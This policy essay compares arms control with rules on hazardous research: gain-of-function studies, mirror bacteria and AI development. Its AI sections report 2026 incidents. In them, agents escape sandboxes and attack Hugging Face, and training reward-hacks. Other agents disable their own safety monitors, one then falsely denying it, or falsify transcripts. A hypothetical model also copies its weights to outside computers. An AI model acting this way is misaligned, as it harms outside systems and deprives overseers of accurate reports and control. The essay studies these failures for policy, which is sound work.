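Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, but could not forbid publication and later accepted revised versions. The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier, who had to get an export licence before his paper came out in 2012. The viruses already existed by the time anyone outside the projects seriously debated the danger.

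In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They kept to it until January 2013, when they ended it themselves. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they had not agreed that the risk was serious, and many regarded the pause as time to explain the benefits of the work to others.

In October 2014, after its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked privately funded laboratories to stop such work voluntarily. The halt affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten. NIH lifted the halt in December 2017, and a new health department policy required a special review before the department funded work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more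 dangerous. The review panel considered only three projects in its first few years. Critics complained that NIH, which wanted to fund the research, also decided which proposals the panel would review.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much angrier, because some people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The virus's origin remains disputed. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of American research institutions, objected that the policy vastly expanded the range of agents and experiments needing review and placed substantial new burdens on researchers.

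The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to a notice quoted in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*, NIH ended its support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the others. The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

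### The American policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one.

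This comes close to an activity-based ban on research. An experiment meant only to improve a vaccine is covered if it carries a substantial risk of producing one of the listed outcomes. Intent still matters in one case, because research meant to produce a listed outcome is covered even if it is unlikely to succeed.

Research that could potentially lead to such an outcome may still receive money after a review:

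1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal might fall under the policy. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
2. If an agency is considering the proposal, they also write a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes.
3. A single independent federal body reviews the assessment and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The funding agency then decides.
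4. If the funded work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements declaring that a project raises no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years, a severe penalty for most universities. The policy only strongly encourages private laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is generally exempt. The United States cannot forbid work abroad, though it can refuse to fund it.

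NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to publish their guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described the work as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The suspension began in May 2025, so it had lasted about a year and a half without the review system meant to replace it.

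### Are the rules too vague and too slow?

The American Society for Microbiology criticised the new policy, saying its broadly defined categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

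They have some reason to worry about the policy's wording. It defines "significant negative societal consequences" as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which is close to circular, although it adds examples such as a surge in hospital admissions. "Altering the host range" could describe the routine work of adapting a virus to mice to test a drug. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to them, but a scientist may not know in advance which experiments will contribute.

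Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, defends the broad approach in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He argues that no number of lists could cover everything the life sciences might produce, so reviewers still have to think about each case. The 2012 policy, for example, applied only to 15 named agents and toxins and missed dangerous experiments on anything else.

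His argument is convincing for deciding which projects need a review, where a mistake means some paperwork and a few months' delay. It is less convincing for a ban backed by a five-year penalty, because cautious institutions will probably avoid legitimate work near the boundary. Published examples of permitted and prohibited experiments, which could change with the science, would help.

Another objection to controls is that they delay research. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funded influenza research, warned that even discussing the concerns could hold up important experiments. Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody had properly weighed the risks and benefits before the H5N1 work began, and that such work has never predicted a pandemic. Prediction is a demanding standard, because research can improve surveillance or vaccines without predicting anything. But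 his point about weighing the risks is a good answer to Fauci, since a review before the experiments would have avoided much of the later disruption. Recombinant DNA research shows that a pause can be short and the rules can loosen as evidence comes in. The American halts on gain-of-function work lasted much longer, mostly because the government was slow to decide what should follow them.

### Mirror bacteria

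Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and organisms use almost exclusively one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had considered making one a worthwhile long-term goal.

In December 2024, 38 scientists (the figure in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises their reasoning. Viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise a mirror bacterium. Immune systems might not respond to it properly either, so it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The bacterium would have fewer nutrients available, and some predictions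 cannot be confirmed without building it. But the possible harm is extreme, and the organism itself would have hardly any practical use.

Several of the scientists had wanted to build a mirror organism but changed their minds after their own analysis. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up work towards a mirror cell. This resembles the pause of 1974, except that the warning came much earlier in the technology's development. The scientists thought the ability to build a mirror organism was at least ten years away, though research on synthetic cells has advanced since then.

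Commitments have followed, but most are not binding. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund. Most of the restrictions do not cover privately funded laboratories, and no treaty specifically forbids creating mirror organisms. The BWC bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but someone who built a mirror bacterium out of curiosity would claim that the work was peaceful.

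Suppliers could close part of this gap, since laboratories usually buy their synthetic DNA from companies. From July 2027, NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. This requirement, too, applies only to funded researchers, but a supplier that screens all its orders would also check those from privately funded customers.

Nobody is known to have built a mirror organism so far, but this is only weak evidence that restraint is working, because nobody yet can. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that experts widely agree that creating one would be a mistake, but finds that preventing it is proving difficult. One reason is that mirror molecules are useful on their own. The body breaks them down slowly, which makes them attractive as drugs, and doctors already give dialysis patients one built mostly from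 right-handed amino acids.

Scientists therefore disagree about how early in the work towards a living mirror bacterium a ban should begin. Banning only the finished organism would leave useful chemistry alone but might come too late if each of the remaining steps was legal and easy, while banning the early steps would stop work on medicines. The Straits Times article proposes closer scrutiny as researchers begin to combine the necessary abilities, much as the Asilomar rules required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. This seems sensible, but someone would have to notice when a project moves from one stage to the next, and private laboratories currently have no general duty to report that.

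## Can AI development cause harm before anything is released?

AI development can cause harm before anything is released, and in 2026 it did. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and a British government institute found that AI models they were testing had attacked outsiders' computer systems. The known damage was limited and consisted mostly of stolen credentials and data and some compromised servers. There is much less evidence for other ways development might cause harm, such as the theft of a model or research that moves too fast for people to supervise.

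METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. While a powerful model is still inside the company, a thief might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue a goal that nobody intended. Any of these could endanger people who never use it. Many developers' safety policies focused on testing a model just before release, much as carmakers crash-test a car. METR thought this would make sense if the main risk were to the customer. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, whose developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result.

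METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release or internal use. A company can end the danger from those uses by withdrawing an online service or telling its staff to stop using a model. But once a model is trained, its weights exist and somebody may steal them. The company could delete them, but it has usually just spent a lot of money producing them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

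An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out long tasks by itself. Developers often train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep them from affecting outside systems. In tests of hacking ability, the agent has to break into a practice target. Developers usually switch off some safety filters for these tests to find out the most the model can do, so a model often has the fewest restrictions during tests of its most dangerous skills.

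In July 2026, agents in such a test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

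Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program that a customer was running on another cloud service. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

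Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR found that the agents that started cheating had usually received a task that a mistake had made impossible. They soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But their messages show that they expected the scoring program to reject such answers, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any score.

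The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task. One described it as arguably unauthorised and then weighed this against the goal. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

### Warnings from training

The first signs had come two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried without success to reach the internet. On 13 May an agent in another run, which had internet access, used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet from environments that OpenAI meant to keep closed.

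One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the software the agents had been exploiting and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect the wider activity until 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

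Training may also have made the attack more likely. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so an agent that cheats undetected becomes more likely to cheat again. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe network settings, which became more common over the run. It says this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July, which is plausible but hard to prove without retraining the model differently.

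### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs it checked. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

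In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of real data in a company's database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything.

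The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack anyway. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three separate incidents.

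Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would include about 43 like these. This is only a rough estimate, because four of the six runs used the same exercise and all six depended on the same faulty set-up.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, found a far higher rate in one hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July. Mythos 5 was the model used in nine of those ten runs, about a fifth of its 43 attempts. But most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

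AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, it set things up so that the agent wrongly concluded the exercise could not be solved within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs too. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how models behave in ordinary use. It is more informative about testing, because AISI says many evaluators used similar settings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

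OpenAI announced stronger sandboxes and monitoring in August. On 20 September, an agent in training and testing got past the new network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, adds that the company had by then acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

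The full number of incidents is unknown. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Many may be trivial, since the episodes under examination are not necessarily break-ins.

### Were these only containment failures?

Anthropic describes its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). On this view, developers should respond with better engineering, by closing the network connections, watching the tests as they run and telling the model clearly which systems it may attack.

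OpenAI's follow-up work gives this view some support. Giving a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

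Those are good reasons to expect fewer incidents of this kind, but not to treat development as harmless. An agent that takes a company's data harms the company whether the model or the sandbox was at fault, just as a laboratory leak harms its victims however the pathogen got out. OpenAI's first round of repairs did not prevent the September escape. Some tests also have to be run without the model's usual safeguards, because they measure what it could do without them.

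Most of the damage came from testing, not from training itself. This matters for policy because a government could restrict hazardous tests without limiting training. But OpenAI's agents were already using a stranger's credential and getting past network limits during training in May. The conditions in training and testing are also much the same. In both, an agent with tools works on a hard task, a program scores the result, and the sandbox is the main protection.

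The harm so far has been modest, but that is less reassuring than it looks. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people, not technical barriers. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot". The incidents show that agents can damage outside systems before anyone has decided to apply the model to anything, and the possible damage grows as the agents become better at hacking. They do not show that a much worse incident is likely.

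Much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. METR got free use of OpenAI's models but no other payment for its investigation, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says it considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. It has since called for independent investigations with deeper access. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and examine the training data.

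### Agents at work inside the company

An agent deployed internally may need access to real code and accounts to be useful, so it can sometimes do damage without escaping. METR warned in 2025 that such an agent might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR also worried that a few employees might secretly use a powerful model for their own ends, which could happen even if the model worked as designed.

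There is some evidence that AI agents used internally have misbehaved, but little that they have caused serious harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. This supports cautious internal use, because staff found the problems before customers could encounter them, but it also shows that tests before internal use cannot catch everything.

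In two cases in October, OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring. One agent, which was repairing a testing system, had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

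The false denial might have been deception, or the agent might have been mistaken about what it had done. Models often make mistakes about their own work, and the monitor could have disappeared as a side effect of the copying. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation. Either way, the programmer received false information about whether the agent was being monitored, and the missing monitor would have made any later misconduct harder to detect.

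METR also found that the agents in the July attack had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, the records developers use to check what an agent did. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, some recorded commands were not the ones the agent had run. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but the same technique could mislead a human investigator.

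On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case. After its context (the text a model has available while it works) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

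The same article quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure in July. OpenAI's account is narrower, describing full administrator access to one research cluster. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for more than a week, though it began shutting them down once it understood what was happening. The July events therefore met only part of the panel's definition, and only for a limited time.

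These cases are hard to find by examining a single model before release. Whether an agent does damage depends on which accounts it can use, who reads the alerts and whether the monitors are running. For this reason, METR (2025) planned to assess the risk of losing control at each company as a whole, not only for individual models.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters and monitoring. The thief can also often use some further training to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it cannot recall the stolen copy even if it does.

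The size of a model's file gives some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than 18 days, and somebody would be much more likely to notice. An insider with a storage device could avoid the limit, so the developer also has to control who can reach the weights.

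METR argues that attackers will be tempted to steal powerful models unless security is strong, and that testing a model before its release does little to prevent this. The reasoning is sound, but it rests on motive and opportunity, not on known thefts. The closest familiar example is a 2023 leak, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta shared them with approved researchers. The leak showed how quickly weights can spread, but Meta had already given them to outsiders, and the model was weak by today's standards.

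The 2026 incidents add only indirect evidence about the theft of model weights. OpenAI's agents reached secrets stored in its cloud systems, which suggests that a skilled human attacker might have got far into the same infrastructure. OpenAI then isolated the research model's weights and tightened access to weights more generally. Its account does not describe anyone copying any weights. Anthropic states that none of its models copied itself out during the three incidents. Theft is therefore a credible danger before release, but the harm it would cause is uncertain, partly because the thief would need enough chips to run the model.

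### AI systems that do AI research

AI might also make AI research so fast that people can no longer check it properly. Agents already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If these agents help build better models, those models can power better agents, and the cycle may speed up.

Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and needs three months to examine each one. If AI agents cut development to two months but examination still takes three, the company will finish the next model before it has finished examining the previous one. It could slow development, examine each model less thoroughly, or have other AI agents do the examining. Using agents for this is risky if they share the faults they are supposed to find.

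Research may not speed up that much, however. If programming takes half of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the time goes to work such as choosing experiments, waiting for chips and interpreting results. Agents would have to speed up most of these steps too to make research many times faster.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own assessment, it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can complete, under human direction, well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, show that more than half of the successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight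 hours needed at least one human intervention. This counts only successful tasks, so it probably understates how much help the agents needed.

OpenAI's agents took on longer and more complex work between January and August 2026, and their success rates generally rose, but they rarely did high-level planning. These results measure how well agents perform tasks, not how fast research as a whole advances, since a company can hand a large share of its programming to agents and still wait just as long for important experiments.

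There is better evidence that people struggle to supervise the agents they already have. METR's investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to study and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants severe problems to eventually trigger automatic shutdowns, because people may respond too slowly.

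But too many agents can overwhelm supervisors even if research is no faster than before. The July attack involved a message board and a badly monitored test, not a sudden speedup in AI research. It is therefore still conjecture that automated research will advance too fast for people to oversee, though it is reasonable to prepare for that. Companies would provide stronger evidence if they reported how quickly their research was advancing, how long they spent examining each model, and how much of their agents' work a person had checked.

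## Does hazardous AI development break the arms control pattern?

Hazardous AI development breaks the arms control pattern only partly. Some AI development can harm outsiders before anyone decides to use the result, and rules that cover only purpose or use would not prevent that harm. But atmospheric nuclear tests and experiments on dangerous pathogens were hazardous in the same way, and governments did restrict some of that work. AI would truly break the pattern if the finished system were so dangerous that no precaution during development could make it safe. People who want to ban superintelligence believe it would be that dangerous.

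The argument that AI breaks the pattern goes roughly as follows:

1. Application control depends on a gap between making a dangerous thing and being harmed by it. During that gap, other people can deter the owner, inspect the stockpile or stop an attack.
2. Advanced AI can close the gap, because a model may do harm while its developer is still training or testing it.
3. Therefore, some rules have to apply to development.

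The conclusion does not quite follow, because it also requires that outsiders cannot protect themselves well enough. If they could, rules on development would be unnecessary. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about this unstated premise.

### Does AI close the gap?

The first premise fits nuclear weapons well. A stored warhead harms nobody until someone decides to use it, and the threat of retaliation can deter whoever makes that decision. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that the whole international security system assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons. Threats are much less useful against accidents because nobody chooses to have one. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches.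 Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but either can make an accidental fire more likely.

Even with nuclear weapons, the gap between possession and use was sometimes very small. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American naval forces, as Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche recall in a September 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika carried in Russian translation.

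The second premise is harder to judge. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that AI does its harm "downstream", when people misuse models that companies have already deployed. Her examples include biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation. In all of these, the gap between development and harm remains, because somebody has to obtain the model and decide to misuse it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although no malicious user was involved and the model had not been released.

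Even in that case, the first warning signs appeared inside OpenAI two months before the attack. There was time to step in, but only OpenAI's staff were in a position to do so. This is a good reason for rules on development, such as a duty to act on alarms or report them to a regulator, but it does not show that harm from AI development arrives without warning.

It is much less certain that a model could cause a catastrophe this way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call that risk speculative, meaning that research might show the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is really zero. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Research could not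 show that the risk of nuclear war is zero, because that risk depends on unpredictable events.

They also doubt that anyone would give a badly behaved system enough power to cause a disaster. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This is a sensible account of how organisations adopt technology, but it is less reassuring about development. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them, and they did so during a test, which is when developers are supposed to discover bad behaviour.

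Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The July attack fits only half of this prediction, since it was useless for passing the test but still compromised another company's servers. The second premise is therefore well supported for limited damage to other people's computers but remains conjecture for catastrophes.

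### Could outsiders protect themselves instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences "downstream" of the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological attacks, they would screen purchases of the necessary materials. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. They have a point, because good password protection makes a company safer from both human and AI intruders.

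Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues against trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Even though enriched uranium is hard to make, nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To delay them longer, governments would have to restrict openly published models, license new ones and perhaps limit where researchers could move. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption now secures online banking.

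This argument is persuasive about misuse, because anyone with a copy of a capable model might misuse it, but less so about accidents during development. Those accidents depend on the companies that train and test the most capable models, and there are few enough of these companies for a regulator to supervise.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government intervention more extraordinary if it targets harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Although they generally prefer rules on use to rules on development, a law requiring companies to isolate their hacking tests and report any escapes would be fairly ordinary by these criteria. The harm has already happened, the burden would fall on the companies whose agents caused it, and a legislature would pass the law through its normal process.

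Downstream defences also leave much of the burden on bystanders. A developer can watch a dangerous test as it runs, but a hospital in another country does not know the test exists. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are badly defended and that governments have done little to help them. These defences are worth building because they also work against human attackers, but they cannot replace precautions by the developer.

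People can accept this policy without accepting the view of AI behind it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is abnormal, slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries advance would be especially dangerous.

### Do the old reasons for leaving research free still hold?

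Negotiators mostly did not restrict weapons research because hostile and peaceful research looked the same, outsiders could not see it, it had civil value, and any harm would come later.

Hostile and peaceful work are at least as similar in AI as in biology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that no "mode" separates a harmful AI system from a peaceful one. A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. By contrast, they say, a country can run nuclear reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The nuclear line is less clear than this suggests, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But the similarity between hostile and peaceful AI work is a problem only for rules based on purpose. If a training run can cause an accident whatever its purpose, inspectors do not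 need to know what the developer intends.

Outsiders can see some AI development. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to track one being built in the United Arab Emirates.

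However, a satellite cannot show what the chips are computing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm.

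Even the visible part of AI development may become harder to detect. Miotti warns that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, reduce the equipment needed so much that monitoring becomes impossible. For example, if these improvements together halved the number of chips needed for a given model every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, which would be much easier to hide.

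The civilian value of AI is a strong argument against a general ban on its development. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders also need capable models, to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. But AI's civilian value is a weak reason to oppose safety rules for dangerous tests, because a company can usually measure a model's hacking skill without letting it reach other people's computers.

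Only the last reason, that harm comes later, is clearly weaker for AI. Governments could tolerate research they could not see or classify as long as they expected to have time to respond when someone began to produce or deploy a weapon. They cannot count on that time if the research itself can cause the harm.

### A well-meaning company loses control of a model

Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in hospital software so that hospitals can repair them. During training, the model earns a higher score each time it breaks into a practice system. Though nobody at the company wants this, the model finds a flaw in its own sandbox, enters a real hospital's network and disrupts the hospital's records. It also copies its weights to rented computers, so the company cannot stop it by shutting down the original.

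Under a rule modelled on the BWC, the company would have to show that the type of model and the amount of computing had a peaceful justification. It could easily do so, because repairing hospital software is a good reason to build a model that can break into it. The model's escape would not change that reason, so the company would probably still be in compliance after the attack. A second company that trained the same model to hold hospitals to ransom would break the rule, even if the model never escaped its sandbox and no hospital was harmed.

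Under the purpose test, a regulator would rarely succeed in arguing that a general-purpose model is more capable than its stated purpose requires, since almost any extra skill has some civil use. The same kind of argument is stronger for anthrax, because several tonnes are more than any vaccine maker needs.

An activity-based rule would apply to both companies. It might say that a model being trained to break into computers must be kept disconnected from outside networks, and that someone with the authority to stop the run must be on duty. If the first company had left a connection open, it would have broken the rule before anyone was hurt, and an inspector could have noticed. A company might still follow the rule exactly and cause harm through a flaw nobody knew about. The rule would also burden many tests that would have been safe without it.

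Liability can also make a well-meaning company careful. If the hospital can sue for its losses, the company has a financial reason to take precautions even without a rule on training. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the victim has to know whom to sue, which Hugging Face at first did not. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in transport, where people can usually trace harm to a faulty product, companies' reputations suffer immediately. The effects of social media are much harder to trace. Liability also helps little when a disaster is so large that the company could not pay for it.

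### Fallout and pathogen research as precedents

Governments have restricted hazardous development before. The Partial Test Ban was partly a response to fallout from tests such as Castle Bravo, and the American research policy of July 2026 withholds federal money from experiments with a substantial risk of making a pathogen more dangerous. Both rules apply whether or not the purpose is hostile. An activity-based rule for hazardous AI development would extend these smaller precedents.

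Klyman and Piliero similarly propose requiring companies to assess the risks of advanced AI systems in secure facilities before deployment. Scientists who developed a system capable of a massive cyberattack would have to meet standards like those for gain-of-function research on lethal pathogens. Klyman and Piliero also suggest sorting laboratories into tiers, with one agency to authorise them and another to shut them down if necessary. These ideas are useful, but an assessment just before deployment would come too late to prevent an accident during training, so the rules would have to apply earlier.

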